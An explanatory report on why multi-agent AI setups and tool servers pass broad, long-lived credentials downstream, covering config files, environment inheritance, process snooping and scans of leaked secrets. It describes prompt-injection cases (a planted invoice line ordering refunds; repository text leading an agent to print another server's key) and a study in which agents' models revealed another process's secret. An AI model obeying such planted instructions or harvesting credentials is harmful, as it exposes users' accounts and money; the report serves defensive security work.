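# Why multi-agent frameworks and tool servers pass full credentials downstream

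## Credentials, agents and tool servers

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action toward a goal and ordinary software carries the action out. Many of those actions happen in other companies' systems, such as a code host, a payment service or a chat service. These systems require a credential, which is data that a program presents to gain access. Developers also run agents in teams, where one agent divides up a task and starts others to do the parts. A team usually holds a few broad, long-lived credentials that every agent and intermediate program in it can use in full, so an agent that exists to post one message a day may also be able to issue refunds.

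The OpenID Foundation, a digital-identity standards body, told the US standards agency NIST that the most pressing threat to agent systems, ahead of any novel exploit, is people lending agents their own passwords, keys and tokens (*Response to NIST Request for Information*, 2026). There are few good figures on how common this is. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities.

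### Why possession is enough

An internet service has no information about the programs that call it except the requests they send. The credential in a request links it to an account, and the service then looks up what that account may do. Most of the credentials that agents use are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them, without proof of identity. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in every way that any other holder can.

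To use a bearer token, the program adds one line to its request, which in the specification's example is `Authorization: Bearer mF_9.B5f-4.1JqM`. Before answering, the service checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the requested action. None of these checks depends on who sent the request. Google Cloud says of its own tokens that if one application passes a token to another, the second can use it just as the first could, and so can anyone who steals it. The alternative is to make the caller prove that it also holds a secret cryptographic key, so that a copied token is useless by itself. Bearer tokens don't require this proof, which makes them easy to use and pass on.

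Some services let account owners limit where a key can be used. The payment company Stripe, for example, lets them restrict a key to listed network addresses, according to its document *API keys*. This stops a thief from using the key at an unlisted address, but it doesn't distinguish between two agents on the same machine, because both send from the same address.

### Keys, tokens and accounts

The harm a misplaced credential can do depends on its lifetime, scope and audience. Its scope is the set of actions or resources it permits. Its audience is the service it was issued for, which is the only one that should accept it.

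| | Lifetime | Scope | Audience | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Usually no expiry date | Varies by service, up to the whole account | The service that issued it | Quick to cancel, but every program with a copy stops |
| Personal access token | Long, sometimes unlimited | At most what its user may do | The service that issued it | As for an API key; also lapses when the user loses access |
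| OAuth access token | Usually minutes or hours | Stated permissions | Ideally one named service | Mostly by expiry |
| Service account | Lasts until someone deletes it | Everything the account may do | Every service where the account has permissions | Disabling it cuts off all its programs |

An API key is a fixed secret string, usually without an expiry date, that a service issues to an account. The access a key gives varies widely. Some Google Cloud keys only identify a project for billing and quotas, while Stripe's *Restricted API keys* warns that any person, agent or system with an account's secret key can do anything in the account, including creating charges, issuing refunds, reading customer data and triggering payouts. Stripe also offers restricted keys, which the owner sets to "none", "read" or "write" for each type of resource. Cancelling a key takes a few clicks, but finding all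 the programs that depend on it takes longer, so Stripe lets an old key and its replacement both work for up to seven days.

A personal access token is a long-lived secret that lets a program act as a particular user. On the code host GitHub, a token can do whatever its owner can do, within any limits the owner sets on it. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes two types. A "classic" token can access every repository in the organisations its owner has access to, plus all the owner's personal repositories. A "fine-grained" token covers the resources of a single user or organisation, and the owner can limit it further to chosen repositories and permissions. GitHub allows tokens that never expire, but it removes any token unused for a year.

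An OAuth access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that an authorization server issues for stated permissions. (OAuth is the standard behind the screen that asks whether an app may see your calendar.) Jones and Hardt recommend that tokens last one hour or less and that each token name its audience, the service it is meant for. One authorization server may issue tokens for several services, and a service that doesn't check the audience might accept a token meant for another. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, updates and extends this advice.

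An access token's short life is its main safety feature, since a service that checks only the token's signature and date will accept it until it expires, even if the issuer has withdrawn it. But an access token often comes with a refresh token, which the program exchanges for new access tokens, and a party that receives both has lasting access. Some systems also depart from the advice to keep tokens short-lived. Members of the OpenID Foundation's working group have seen live systems that store tokens with four-month lifetimes for agents to use. *Tokens*, from the workplace chat service Slack, lists workflow tokens that expire after 15 minutes at most and service tokens that never expire.

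A service account belongs to software rather than a person. A program needs a separate credential to act as the account, and Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* states that an application that does so has access to everything the account can access. The application can obtain short-lived tokens automatically, which is better, or it can hold a service account key, a private key that lets it request such tokens at any time. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing service account keys* compares having that key to knowing a user's password, and by default the key works until someone deletes it.

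### The chain from user to outside service

Agents usually call outside services through a tool server, a program that offers tools to an agent and calls the services for it. A tool is a named function with a description, such as "list invoices" or "post message". Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common protocol for connecting agents to them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that counted 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

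The program that runs the agent and starts or connects to its tool servers is the host application. A coding editor with a built-in assistant is one example. In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host creates a separate client, a small connecting component, for each server. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. Put in order, the chain looks like this:

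```
user → agent → subagent → tool server → outside service
```

In the Model Context Protocol's overview, the host first requests a list of tools from each server and merges the lists into one for the model. The model picks a tool and writes a call containing the tool's name and some arguments, such as a city and a unit of temperature for a weather tool. The host intercepts the call and routes it to the right server, which does the work and returns the result. The host then adds the result to the conversation. When the work involves an outside service, the tool server typically attaches the credential as it does the work. The key therefore doesn't have to appear in the model's text, and the request to the outside service doesn't have to show that a model was involved.

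Tool servers can be local or remote. A local stdio server is a process that communicates with its host through standard input and output, and it usually receives its key from the host as an environment variable at startup. A remote server runs on someone else's machine and typically serves many clients at once. Under the Model Context Protocol's design, no server should be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server. A server's credential still determines what it can do at the outside service.

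Real delegation chains are more complicated than the diagram. Surapani and colleagues add an operator between the user and the agent. The operator is the organisation that configures the agent and supplies the credentials. They also point out that delegation can branch and merge. The OpenID Foundation notes that when a request has passed through several agents, the final service may learn only which agent came last.

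### The example team

Suppose a small software company wants to check each week whether its invoices match the work it has delivered. It sets up a coordinator agent that directs three subagents. The code reader looks through one repository and lists the finished features. The invoice checker compares that list with the week's invoices. The poster writes the result to a single chat channel. Three tool servers connect the agents to GitHub, Stripe and Slack.

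The company gives the team three credentials, all of them broad:

- For the code host, a classic personal access token with read and write permission, which belongs to the engineer who set the team up. It reaches every repository that she can reach.
- For the payment service, the account's secret key.
- For the chat service, a bot token, which acts as the app's own bot user and not as a person. Its scopes cover reading and posting in every channel open to the bot. The company has left off the optional rotation that, in Slack's *Using token rotation*, cuts a token's life to 12 hours.

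Nobody here has been reckless. Each credential is of a kind its service normally issues, and each works on the first try. But the three jobs only require reading one repository, reading invoices and posting in one channel, and most of what the credentials permit is unnecessary for them.

### What it means to pass a full credential downstream

A party passes a full credential downstream when the next party can then do everything the credential permits, regardless of what its task requires. There is nothing wrong with this if the task requires every permitted action. The problem is surplus access, meaning permitted actions that the task does not require. The definition applies whether or not the next party ever uses the surplus.

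This can happen in three ways, and they call for different repairs.

**Handing over the secret** means giving the next party the string itself. When the host starts the Stripe tool server and gives it the company's secret key, the server can do anything the company can do with that key. It can keep a copy, pass the copy on, and use it from another machine (unless an IP address restriction applies). This access continues after the task is over, until someone changes or revokes the key at Stripe.

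**An agent can use a secret without seeing it.** The invoice checker may never hold the Stripe key, but it can call the tool server that does. Key stores work similarly. According to Google Cloud, they let an application use a private key without revealing it, and they can log each use. This reduces the risk of theft, since the agent has no key to copy and loses its access when the connection closes. It does not by itself limit what the agent can do while connected. The agent has the key's full authority if the tool server offers every operation the key permits, and much less if the server offers only "list invoices". The server has the key's full authority in both cases.

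When **several parties run under one account**, each agent may even have its own secret. If the company created one service account for the whole team and issued three keys to it, the three subagents would hold different keys with identical permissions. The permissions of a shared account also tend to grow. Google Cloud warns that when applications share an account and their needs diverge, the owner may have to grant the account access to more and more resources, and every application using it gets all of that access.

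A team can do all three at once, and fixing one doesn't fix the others. For example, moving the Stripe key into a key store doesn't stop a tool server from issuing a refund for any agent that requests one.

### Least privilege, narrowing and the confused deputy

Security engineers judge all this by the principle of least privilege. Stripe says a key should have only the permissions it needs to do its job. In the notation above, *U* should equal *N*.

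In narrowing, which the technical literature also calls attenuation, each party in a chain gives the next one less authority than it holds itself. Otsuka and colleagues make it a rule that permissions may shrink but must never grow at each step of delegation, so that no subagent ends up with powers the original person did not grant. In the example, the coordinator would pass the invoice checker a credential that only allows it to read invoices. This requires a way to produce the narrower credential and a service that will accept it.

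The classic way surplus authority causes harm is the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its own legitimate authority for that person's purpose. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read, as a version of the same problem. Suppose a customer gets a line onto an invoice telling the reader to refund the last three payments. The invoice checker reads the line, the model follows it, and the tool server sends Stripe a refund request with a valid key. The customer had no right to order the refund, but Stripe checks only the key, which permits it. With a key that could only read invoices, the same request would fail. The trick would still work on the model, and an agent that can read every customer's invoices could still leak them.

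## How a key gets from a configuration file into a tool server

To let the invoice checker read invoices, the engineer in the example has to get the company's Stripe key into the tool server that will call Stripe. If that server is a local stdio server, she usually pastes the key into a configuration file that the host application reads. An entry for a payment server looks roughly like this:

```json
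{
  "mcpServers": {
    "payments": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "example-payments-server"],
      "env": {
        "PAYMENTS_API_KEY": "<secret key goes here>"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The `command` and `args` fields tell the host which program to start. Here it is npx, which downloads a JavaScript package if necessary and runs it. The `env` block lists environment variables for the new process. The engineer saves the file and restarts the host, and the rest happens automatically:

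1. The host reads the file and finds the entry for the server.
2. It puts together an environment for the new process from a few general variables, such as the location of the user's home folder, and everything in the `env` block.
3. It asks the operating system to start the program with this environment, and connects to the program's standard input and output.
4. The server looks up `PAYMENTS_API_KEY` by name and keeps the value in memory.
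5. For each tool call that needs the payment service, the server builds a request, attaches the key and sends it.

Under the protocol's own rules, local servers take their credentials from the environment, so the engineer is following the intended route.

The host handles the key as plain text. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, lets users set a command, arguments, environment variables, a working folder and a timeout for each server, and choose which of the server's tools the model may use. None of these settings changes what the key permits at the service. An engineer who wants a read-only Stripe key has to create one at Stripe before pasting it into the configuration. The server also launches normally if she pastes the full secret key instead.

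The launch command also determines which code receives the key. With npx, or its Python counterpart uvx, that code may have come from a public package registry a few seconds earlier.

### The Grafana and GitHub servers

Grafana, which makes monitoring dashboards, documents a typical set-up for its tool server in *Claude Desktop*, a guide to connecting the server to Anthropic's desktop app. The user creates a token for a Grafana service account, opens `claude_desktop_config.json`, and puts the token in the `env` block next to the address of the Grafana installation. She then quits the app completely, restarts it, and asks the model to list her dashboards.

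Adding `--disable-write` to the server's arguments turns on a read-only mode, which Grafana provides to prevent accidental changes. The token keeps all its permissions, so a program that copies it can still use them.

The token's permissions depend on what the user granted the service account. Grafana's *Client configuration examples* tells users to grant the permissions their tools need, but suggests the built-in Editor role as a simple option for people who don't want to tune every scope. It acknowledges that this role is broader than least privilege. The server also accepts a username and password instead of a token.

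The token takes a slightly longer route to GitHub's server. In the instructions for version 1.4.0 (GitHub, 2026), the host starts the server inside a Docker container, which runs it separately from the rest of the machine. The host puts the user's personal access token into the environment of the `docker` command. The command includes the argument `-e GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN`, with no value after the name, so Docker copies the variable into the container. The token is then in the environments of both the `docker` command and the server.

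GitHub advises users to grant only the necessary permissions, use separate tokens for different projects and replace them regularly. The first permission it lists is `repo`, which on a classic token includes write access. GitHub also lists `repo` as the required scope for read-only tools, such as the one that fetches build logs. A user who follows the advice can still have a token that allows much more than the example's code reader needs.

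Grafana and GitHub now both offer a way to keep the secret out of the configuration file. Grafana's newer option is an extension that the user opens in Claude Desktop, which then asks for the address and credentials. Grafana warns that these extensions are not code-signed. For GitHub's local server, a documentation change that the contributor SamMorrowDrums (2026) prepared in June describes OAuth login as the default on github.com and the personal access token as an alternative. In July, GitHub (2026) announced that its stdio server uses "URL elicitation" for login, which means the server asks the host to show the user a link to open. The user doesn't have to paste a token, but the server still ends up holding one.

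### What a child process inherits

By default, a program that starts another gives the new process a copy of its own environment. On a developer's machine, that environment often contains secrets unrelated to the tool server. GitHub's instructions, for example, suggest using `export` to store the personal access token in an environment variable, so that several host applications can use it. If a host started from the same shell passes on its whole environment, the Slack server also gets the GitHub token.

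The official Python SDK for MCP avoids this. In the launch code documented in Model Context Protocol's *stdio*, a function collects only the variables deemed "safe to inherit". These include HOME, PATH and USER, which hold the location of the user's files, the directories to search for programs and the username. The function skips any value that contains a shell function, because that is a security risk. The SDK then adds the variables from the configuration, which override any inherited variables with the same name. A server started this way receives its own key but not the keys configured for other servers.

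Host applications don't have to follow this example, and passing only a short list of variables can cause failures. In September 2025, the developer fbricon (2025) found that his tool servers didn't start in Continue, an open-source coding assistant. He managed his Node.js versions with asdf, and Continue couldn't find npx on his machine. He traced the failure to missing variables, since Continue was passing little more than PATH. In pull request 7709, he proposed passing all of Continue's own variables to each server. He wrote that he saw no reason to ignore the others by default, but that if there was one, passing HOME and perhaps a couple more would also work.

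Limiting which environment variables a tool server receives helps protect the secrets people keep in them. But a missing variable causes an error on the first launch, while an extra one causes no visible problem, so a developer trying to fix a launch might understandably pass them all.

A pull request is only a proposal, but later evidence suggests indirectly that Continue did go on to pass large environments. In October 2025, a proposed troubleshooting text for Continue (2025) covered launches that failed on macOS because the environment was too large. A host that passed only PATH and HOME would be unlikely to have this problem.

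Restricting inheritance can leave tool servers without the secrets they need if users have no other way to supply them. The bug report *Cursor 1.0 broke ENV forwarding from Cursor -> MCP server* comes from a team using the coding editor Cursor. The team shared one configuration file, and each member kept personal secrets in a separate file. A plugin loaded these secrets into the editor's environment, and from there they reached the tool servers until the update to version 1.0.

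Another developer wanted to give a server short-lived values that changed with every launch. According to *Cursor-agent launch-scoped MCP env/config overrides for stdio servers*, variables set on the agent's process didn't reliably reach the server, so the developer's program temporarily wrote the values into Cursor's global configuration file. This put values on disk that could have stayed in memory. Both this account and the previous one are users' descriptions of their own set-ups.

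### Options that hold secrets back

Several vendors now filter what child processes receive, and their defaults differ.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex lets users choose individually which environment variables a tool server receives. OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* describes two settings for this. The `env` setting gives a server new values, and `env_vars` names existing variables that Codex may forward. Originally, though, shell commands inherited Codex's whole environment, including the key used to pay for model use. OpenAI's developers decided this was not a good default and added a policy setting to control it.

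Before Gemini CLI starts a tool server, it removes inherited environment variables whose names contain words such as TOKEN, SECRET, PASSWORD, KEY or AUTH. It also removes its own keys and anything that looks like a certificate or private key. This filtering is on by default, so it also covers people who haven't heard of it. It can still miss secrets in variables with other names. `DATABASE_URL`, for example, matches none of the listed words, but database addresses often contain a password.

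Users can switch on a broader filter in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` to 1. The filter strips credentials from the environments of shell commands, hooks (scripts that run at fixed points in a session) and stdio servers. According to Anthropic, these include its own credentials, those of cloud providers, any other variable that Claude Code recognises as a credential, and passwords inside the addresses of package registries. The stated purpose is to limit what an attacker can extract through prompt injection. Claude Code's GitHub integration sets the option automatically when configured to accept requests from users without write access.

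Filters like these are good at stopping keys from spreading by accident. They would keep the Slack server from picking up the GitHub token in the engineer's shell, but they do much less about a key the server is supposed to have. Gemini CLI exempts any variable the user names in a server's `env` block, because it treats naming the variable as informed consent to share it with that server. That seems reasonable, since the server couldn't work otherwise. But an engineer who consents to share the Stripe key also consents to refunds and payouts, whether or not she thought about them.

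### One process, one identity

A process gets its environment once, when it starts. The host can't replace the variables in a running server, so the engineer has to restart the server after changing a key. Until then, the server makes every request with the old key.

Suppose the coordinator and the invoice checker run in the same host and share its connection to the Stripe server. The server attaches the same key whether the invoice checker requests a list of invoices or the coordinator requests a refund. The host might add a label identifying the agent that made the call, and a server designed to check that label could refuse some requests. Stripe would still receive the same key for the same account, and its records wouldn't show which agent made each request.

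The engineer could get around this by configuring the server twice, once with a read-only key and once with a full one. The host would then start two processes with different authority. She would also have to restrict the invoice checker to the read-only process, because hosts normally merge the tools of all their servers into one list.

A credential is shared more widely when a server listens on a network port, as Grafana's can. Grafana's documented Docker command starts the server with a single service account token, and in HTTP mode that process can serve many clients. The accompanying example client configuration for the VS Code editor contains a connection type and an address but no credential. Any client that connects this way acts as the same service account, so unless something else checks who is calling, anyone who can reach the port can use the token's permissions.

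### Copies in files, logs and backups

*Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, published in April 2025 by the security company Trail of Bits, found long-lived keys stored on disk in plain text, often in files that any user of the machine could read. It found this with the official servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps, and with third-party tools. It called the practice widespread but gave examples rather than a count.

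Claude Desktop's configuration file on macOS, for example, had the permissions `-rw-r--r--`, which let the owner change the file and everyone else read it. Other users can open the file only if they can also enter the folders above it. The permissions don't protect the file from programs that run as the owner. Malware that the engineer starts by mistake can read even her private files, and it can find the configuration easily because host applications keep it in predictable places. An attacker could also read the file through a flaw in an unrelated program that gives access to files.

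GitHub recommends restricting the configuration file's permissions with `chmod 600`, which keeps other users from reading or changing it. Trail of Bits considers this a stopgap and prefers the credential stores built into Windows and macOS, which encrypt secrets automatically.

A user can also keep the key out of the file by writing a reference such as `$GITHUB_PAT`, which the host replaces with the variable's value at launch. VS Code can prompt for the token instead. But GitHub notes that some applications, including the editor Windsurf, require the token itself in the file. Adrian, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity, described the same problem in *Is there a way to retrieve secrets*. He normally supplied tokens from a password manager and had easily got this working in Gemini CLI. In Antigravity, references in the tool server configuration didn't seem to work, so he was left with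 saving the tokens themselves.

Command-line arguments are a worse place for a key than the environment, because on many systems any user can list the running programs with their arguments. For this reason, MongoDB decided in the ticket *Insecure practice of passing secrets via command line arguments* to change its tool server's documentation to recommend environment variables for anything that may contain credentials. Some of Grafana's and GitHub's Docker examples still have the user type the token into the command, where it may also end up in the shell's history.

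Keys can also end up in log files. Trail of Bits found tools that have users type a key into the chat and rely on the model to pass it to the right server. The host often then saves the conversation, including the key. In the researchers' tests, Cursor and Windsurf kept these logs in files that any user on the machine could read. A malicious tool server might also steal the key from the conversation history without reading the disk. Claude Code has a setting that stops it from writing prompt histories and transcripts, but the session then can't be resumed.

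A community-built server for the design tool Figma let users set their token through a tool call, so the token appeared in the conversation. The server then saved the token to a file in the user's home folder, using a function that creates files everyone can read and, on machines with lax default settings, everyone can write to. An attacker with write access could replace the user's token with one for their own account, and the user would go on saving confidential designs there without noticing.

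A backup program that copies the home folder to cloud storage also copies the keys, and anyone who gets into the storage can read them. Some host applications also make their own copies. Anthropic states that Claude Code automatically backs up its configuration files and keeps the five most recent versions, so a key can remain in an older copy after the user has deleted it from the current file. Cancelling the key at the service is the only way to make all the copies useless at once.

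### Reading a key from another process

Even a key that is never written to disk may be easy to read. On Linux, the environment variables a process received at launch appear in a file under the system folder `/proc`, which the same user's other processes can normally open. Tool servers usually run as the same user as the agent that starts them. For example, the software company ActiveViam's *atoti_ai.StdioMcpServerConfig* specifies that a local server runs under the same operating system account as the session that launched it.

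*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested whether command-line agents do anything to prevent this. It compared Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI with operating systems and used thirteen experiments to see which protections existed in practice. All runs took place in containers, and all three agents used the model gpt-6.1-sol. In part of experiment E13, an agent tried to read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user.

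The researchers did this in two ways. In the scripted runs, they replaced the model with a script that issued the agent's own tool calls. This takes the model's judgement out of the picture and shows whether the surrounding software blocks the action. It didn't under any of the three agents. In the other runs, a real model received a request to read the secret, five times with each agent:

| Agent | Environment readable in the scripted run | Runs in which the real model revealed the secret |
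|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Code | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | 0 of 5 |

In Gemini CLI, the model masked the secret each time before printing it. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's behaviour rather than to a barrier in the software. Since the model was the same throughout, the instructions and tools that each program gives it probably contributed to the difference. Li and colleagues explain a similar difference in another of their experiments this way.

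The samples in the last column are small. The researchers calculate that five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, and by the same formula zero out of five is compatible with a rate as high as 43%, so it would be a mistake to rely on Gemini CLI's masking. The scripted result doesn't depend on sample size in the same way, because it shows that the software allowed the read. This is to be expected, since operating systems mainly protect users from each other, and here the agent and its target belong to the same user.

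For the example team, this undoes some of the separation between the tool servers. Suppose the code reader can run shell commands on the engineer's machine, under her account. It has no Stripe tools, and the host has never given it the Stripe key. If an attacker plants instructions in the repository it reads, the agent might still read the Stripe server's environment and print the full key. The key would probably also stay in the session's transcript, since in another experiment Li and colleagues found fetched web content there after the task in all 15 runs.

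Running the server in Docker doesn't necessarily help, because the `docker` command that started it runs as the engineer and has the token in its own environment. Logging in to get the token after launch helps somewhat more because, as Li and colleagues point out, the file in `/proc` shows only the values set when the process started, not those the program assigns later.

Claude Code's scrubbing option also addresses this route on Linux by running shell commands in a separate process namespace, where they can't see the host's other processes or read their environments. As a result, commands that list or stop processes no longer work on anything outside that namespace. Anthropic describes this isolation only for shell commands, so it may not stop one tool server from reading another's environment.

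## What scans of tool servers and configuration files have found

Much of the code for tool servers is public on GitHub, and so are many configuration files that their owners probably meant to keep private. Since 2025, several teams have searched this material to see how common the example company's set-up is. Most work for companies that sell protection against the problem they measured, and some of their headlines overstate their findings.

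### Which credentials servers ask for

In October 2025, Astrix, a company that sells tools for managing the credentials that software uses, published a study of open-source tool servers, *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025). GitHub's search interface returns at most 1,000 results per query, so the team ran many narrow queries, such as one for the file name `claude_desktop_config.json`, and took the results with the most stars from users. This produced 5,205 repositories. The team downloaded each repository's README, where developers usually explain how to set up their program, and used a language model to work out whether the repository contained a real tool server, what kind of credential the server needed and how users supplied it.

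The "5,200 servers" in the study's full title are repositories. About 30% of them didn't contain a real server, so the percentages describe roughly 3,600 servers.

| Finding | Share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a credential | 88% | All servers |
| Uses an API key or access token | 53% | All servers |
| Uses OAuth | 8.5% | All servers |
| Needs a credential of a type the model couldn't identify | 26.4% | All servers |
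| Takes its API key from an environment variable | 79% | Servers that use API keys |

The shares for keys and tokens, OAuth and unidentified credentials total 87.9%, which matches the 88% of servers that need a credential. The remaining 12% apparently need none. Skverer mentions servers that work with local files or control a browser, which rely on the user's existing access to the machine.

Depending on what the unidentified credentials are, static keys could account for as many as about four in five servers, or OAuth for as much as 35%. Static keys would be more common than OAuth even in the second case, so the main finding holds if the model classified the other servers correctly. Skverer doesn't report how often the model's answers agreed with a human reader's, and he thinks it was probably wrong about whether some servers need a credential at all.

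The 79% covers only servers that use API keys. API keys and access tokens together account for 53% of servers, so that 79% equals at most 42% of all servers. The figure is high partly because host applications normally pass keys to local servers as environment variables at launch.

The 79% figure also reveals little about where users keep their keys. Astrix's own remedy, a free program called MCP Secret Wrapper, fetches a secret from an encrypted vault and starts the server with the secret in an environment variable. A server started this way would still count toward the 79%. The company's press release, *Astrix Researchers Uncover Credential Risk in the Majority of MCP Servers* (Katz, 2025), describes the credentials as hard-coded, meaning written directly into code or configuration. A README can't establish that, because it names the variable to set, and users may fill it from a text file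 or a vault.

Astrix has a commercial interest here, since it sells a product that gives agents short-lived credentials with limited permissions. Still, Skverer openly acknowledges that the free wrapper doesn't narrow a secret's permissions or shorten its lifetime.

He traces the use of static keys to the first example servers released with the Model Context Protocol. The GitHub and GitLab examples used personal access tokens, and the Postgres example used a plain username and password. The official examples have since improved, but thousands of developers had already followed the pattern in their own servers.

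It is hard to tell whether the OAuth share has risen since. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, November 2026) still relied on Astrix's percentages to show that static secrets are the norm. Some prominent servers, including GitHub's, now offer OAuth login. But in a study that counts every repository once, a change to one server would barely affect the result, however many people use it. Counts of leaked keys can't show whether the share has risen either, because they leave out servers whose users haven't leaked anything.

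### Servers that don't check who is calling

Astrix's figures cover the connection between a tool server and the outside service. The connection between the agent and the tool server needs its own protection, which a server can lack whatever credential it uses with the service.

*Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, by the security company Trend Micro, describes how either the server can hold the credential for a data source, or the client can hold an OAuth token or API key and pass it to the server. Trend Micro considers the client safer in theory if developers implement it well, for example with a token that the client obtains when needed and keeps in a vault. A server that holds the credential, as Grafana's can, has to check its callers.

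DSE Experts, a consultancy that sells AI security assessments, tried to measure how often remote servers have no authentication. In August 2026, it published *We Scanned 463 Public MCP Configs*, which covered 463 public configuration files listing 998 servers. Of the 163 remote servers, 109 had no authentication in their configuration entries. The consultancy's headline was that two thirds of remote servers have no authentication.

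The scan of configuration files probably overestimates how many servers are unprotected. Under the Model Context Protocol, a host can log in to a remote server through OAuth when it first connects. The configuration entry then needs only an address, so the server would look unprotected in the scan. Other servers may offer only public information, such as product documentation, and need no authentication. Researchers would have to send requests to the servers to find out how many are open. The consultancy is still right to advise operators not to assume that clients authenticate unless the server requires it.

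Static keys and open servers therefore need separate fixes. Suppose the example company ran its Stripe tool server on a network port without a login. Replacing the server's static key with an OAuth token wouldn't stop a stranger from requesting a refund through it. Adding a login would, but the server would still hold a key that permits refunds and payouts.

### Keys in published configuration files

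GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, searches public GitHub for them and reports the results every year. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counts 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid. The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) dates this count to 2025, the protocol's first full year.

A valid secret is one that the service still accepts. The other 91% could include keys that their owners have cancelled, but Help Net Security's *AI frenzy feeds credential chaos, secrets leak through code, tools, and infrastructure* points out that some credentials that can't be checked automatically still provide meaningful access. So 2,117 is best read as a minimum for the number of working keys in these files.

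According to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*, GitGuardian counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes to a repository) that year. Fewer than one in a thousand of these were in MCP files. These counts cover only what developers publish, so they are little help in estimating how many keys sit in configuration files that never leave developers' machines.

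Five types of key make up about two thirds of the leaks. The report's web page, GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026*, lists them:

| Type of secret | Share |
|---|---|
| Google API key | 19.2% |
| PostgreSQL connection string | 14% |
| Firecrawl API key | 11.9% |
| Perplexity API key | 11.2% |
| Brave Search API key | 11% |

The page is inconsistent about what these percentages are shares of. The chart's title refers to valid secrets, but the text gives the 14% for PostgreSQL as a share of all secrets leaked in MCP files. That 14% would be about 300 leaked connection strings if the base is valid secrets, or about 3,400 if it is all leaked secrets.

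Some types of credentials can do more harm than others if stolen. A thief with a Brave Search key can probably do little more than run searches at someone else's expense. A PostgreSQL connection string often contains a database's address, a username and a password, and the damage depends on what that user is allowed to do in the database.

GitGuardian puts much of the blame on documentation. Popular set-up guides often tell users to put keys directly into configuration files, command-line arguments or connection strings, as the Grafana and GitHub instructions did. Developers copy the sample configuration, replace the placeholder with a real key and sometimes publish the result.

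Placeholders can also inflate a count of leaks. DSE Experts initially counted 145 committed credentials in its 463 files. Before publishing, the team checked the values and found that 107 were placeholders such as `<your-api-key>`. Others were references that kept the secret out of the file, such as `op://vault/item/field`, which points to an entry in the password manager 1Password. After the team corrected the scanner, 27 credentials remained.

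The consultancy deserves credit for publishing the mistake, since the larger number would have attracted more attention. Its tool had passed 843 tests the day before, all on examples its developers had made up. The same error doesn't affect GitGuardian's count of 2,117 valid secrets, because no service accepts a placeholder. The accuracy of GitGuardian's total of 24,008 depends on how well its software filters out placeholders.

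### Secrets saved with approved commands

An agent's credentials can also accumulate in files other than a tool server's configuration. When Claude Code asks for permission to run a shell command, one of the answers the user can choose is "Yes, and don't ask again". Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* explains that this answer saves the exact command in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a file in the project folder. Approving `PGPASSWORD=<password> psql -h db.example.com` this way therefore saves the database password in that file.

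In November 2026, the software security company Apiiro published a study of how often Claude Code's "don't ask again" files end up on GitHub. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that Apiiro found 104,185 public copies, of which 1,122 contained at least one secret. More than a third of the secrets were credentials for direct access to a database. Others included 43 SSH logins (used to control a machine remotely) for public servers, 42 tokens for GitHub, GitLab and the package registry npm, and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. Apiiro didn't test whether any of the secrets worked, but one company it notified confirmed that its key had been live.

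News reports gave different totals for the study. The breakdown in KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026), combined with the figures on Slashdot, shows how they fit together:

| Number | What Apiiro counted |
|---|---|
| 1,122 | Copies of `settings.local.json` with at least one secret |
| 1,379 | Different secrets in those copies |
| 734 | More secrets that survive only in version history, in 509 repositories |
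| 298 | Copies of the shared file `settings.json` with secrets |
| 2,539 | Secrets in all these places and in saved agent conversations, in 1,994 repositories |

The larger total, which Smith (2026) used in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, includes 1,160 secrets from outside the current copies of `settings.local.json`. Of these, 734 came from version history and 426 from the shared files and saved conversations.

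Some outlets mistakenly reported counts of files as counts of secrets. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reported 1,122 secrets and another 1,160 elsewhere, a total of 2,282 instead of 2,539. TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026) made the same mistake when it wrote that two popular scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, had both missed 215 of roughly 1,100 secrets.

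The scanners missed passwords because they look for strings with a recognisable format, such as the fixed prefix that many API keys have. A password that a person made up can look like any other word, even when it follows `PGPASSWORD=`.

Only 1.1% of the published files contained a secret, but the risk is higher for people who use Claude Code heavily, because each approval can add another command to the file. According to KIberblick, Apiiro found a real secret in one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes, but in fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. Apiiro also reproduced the behaviour with newer models, which suggests that the cause is how Claude Code stores approvals. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro examined, only Claude Code wrote complete commands to a project file by default.

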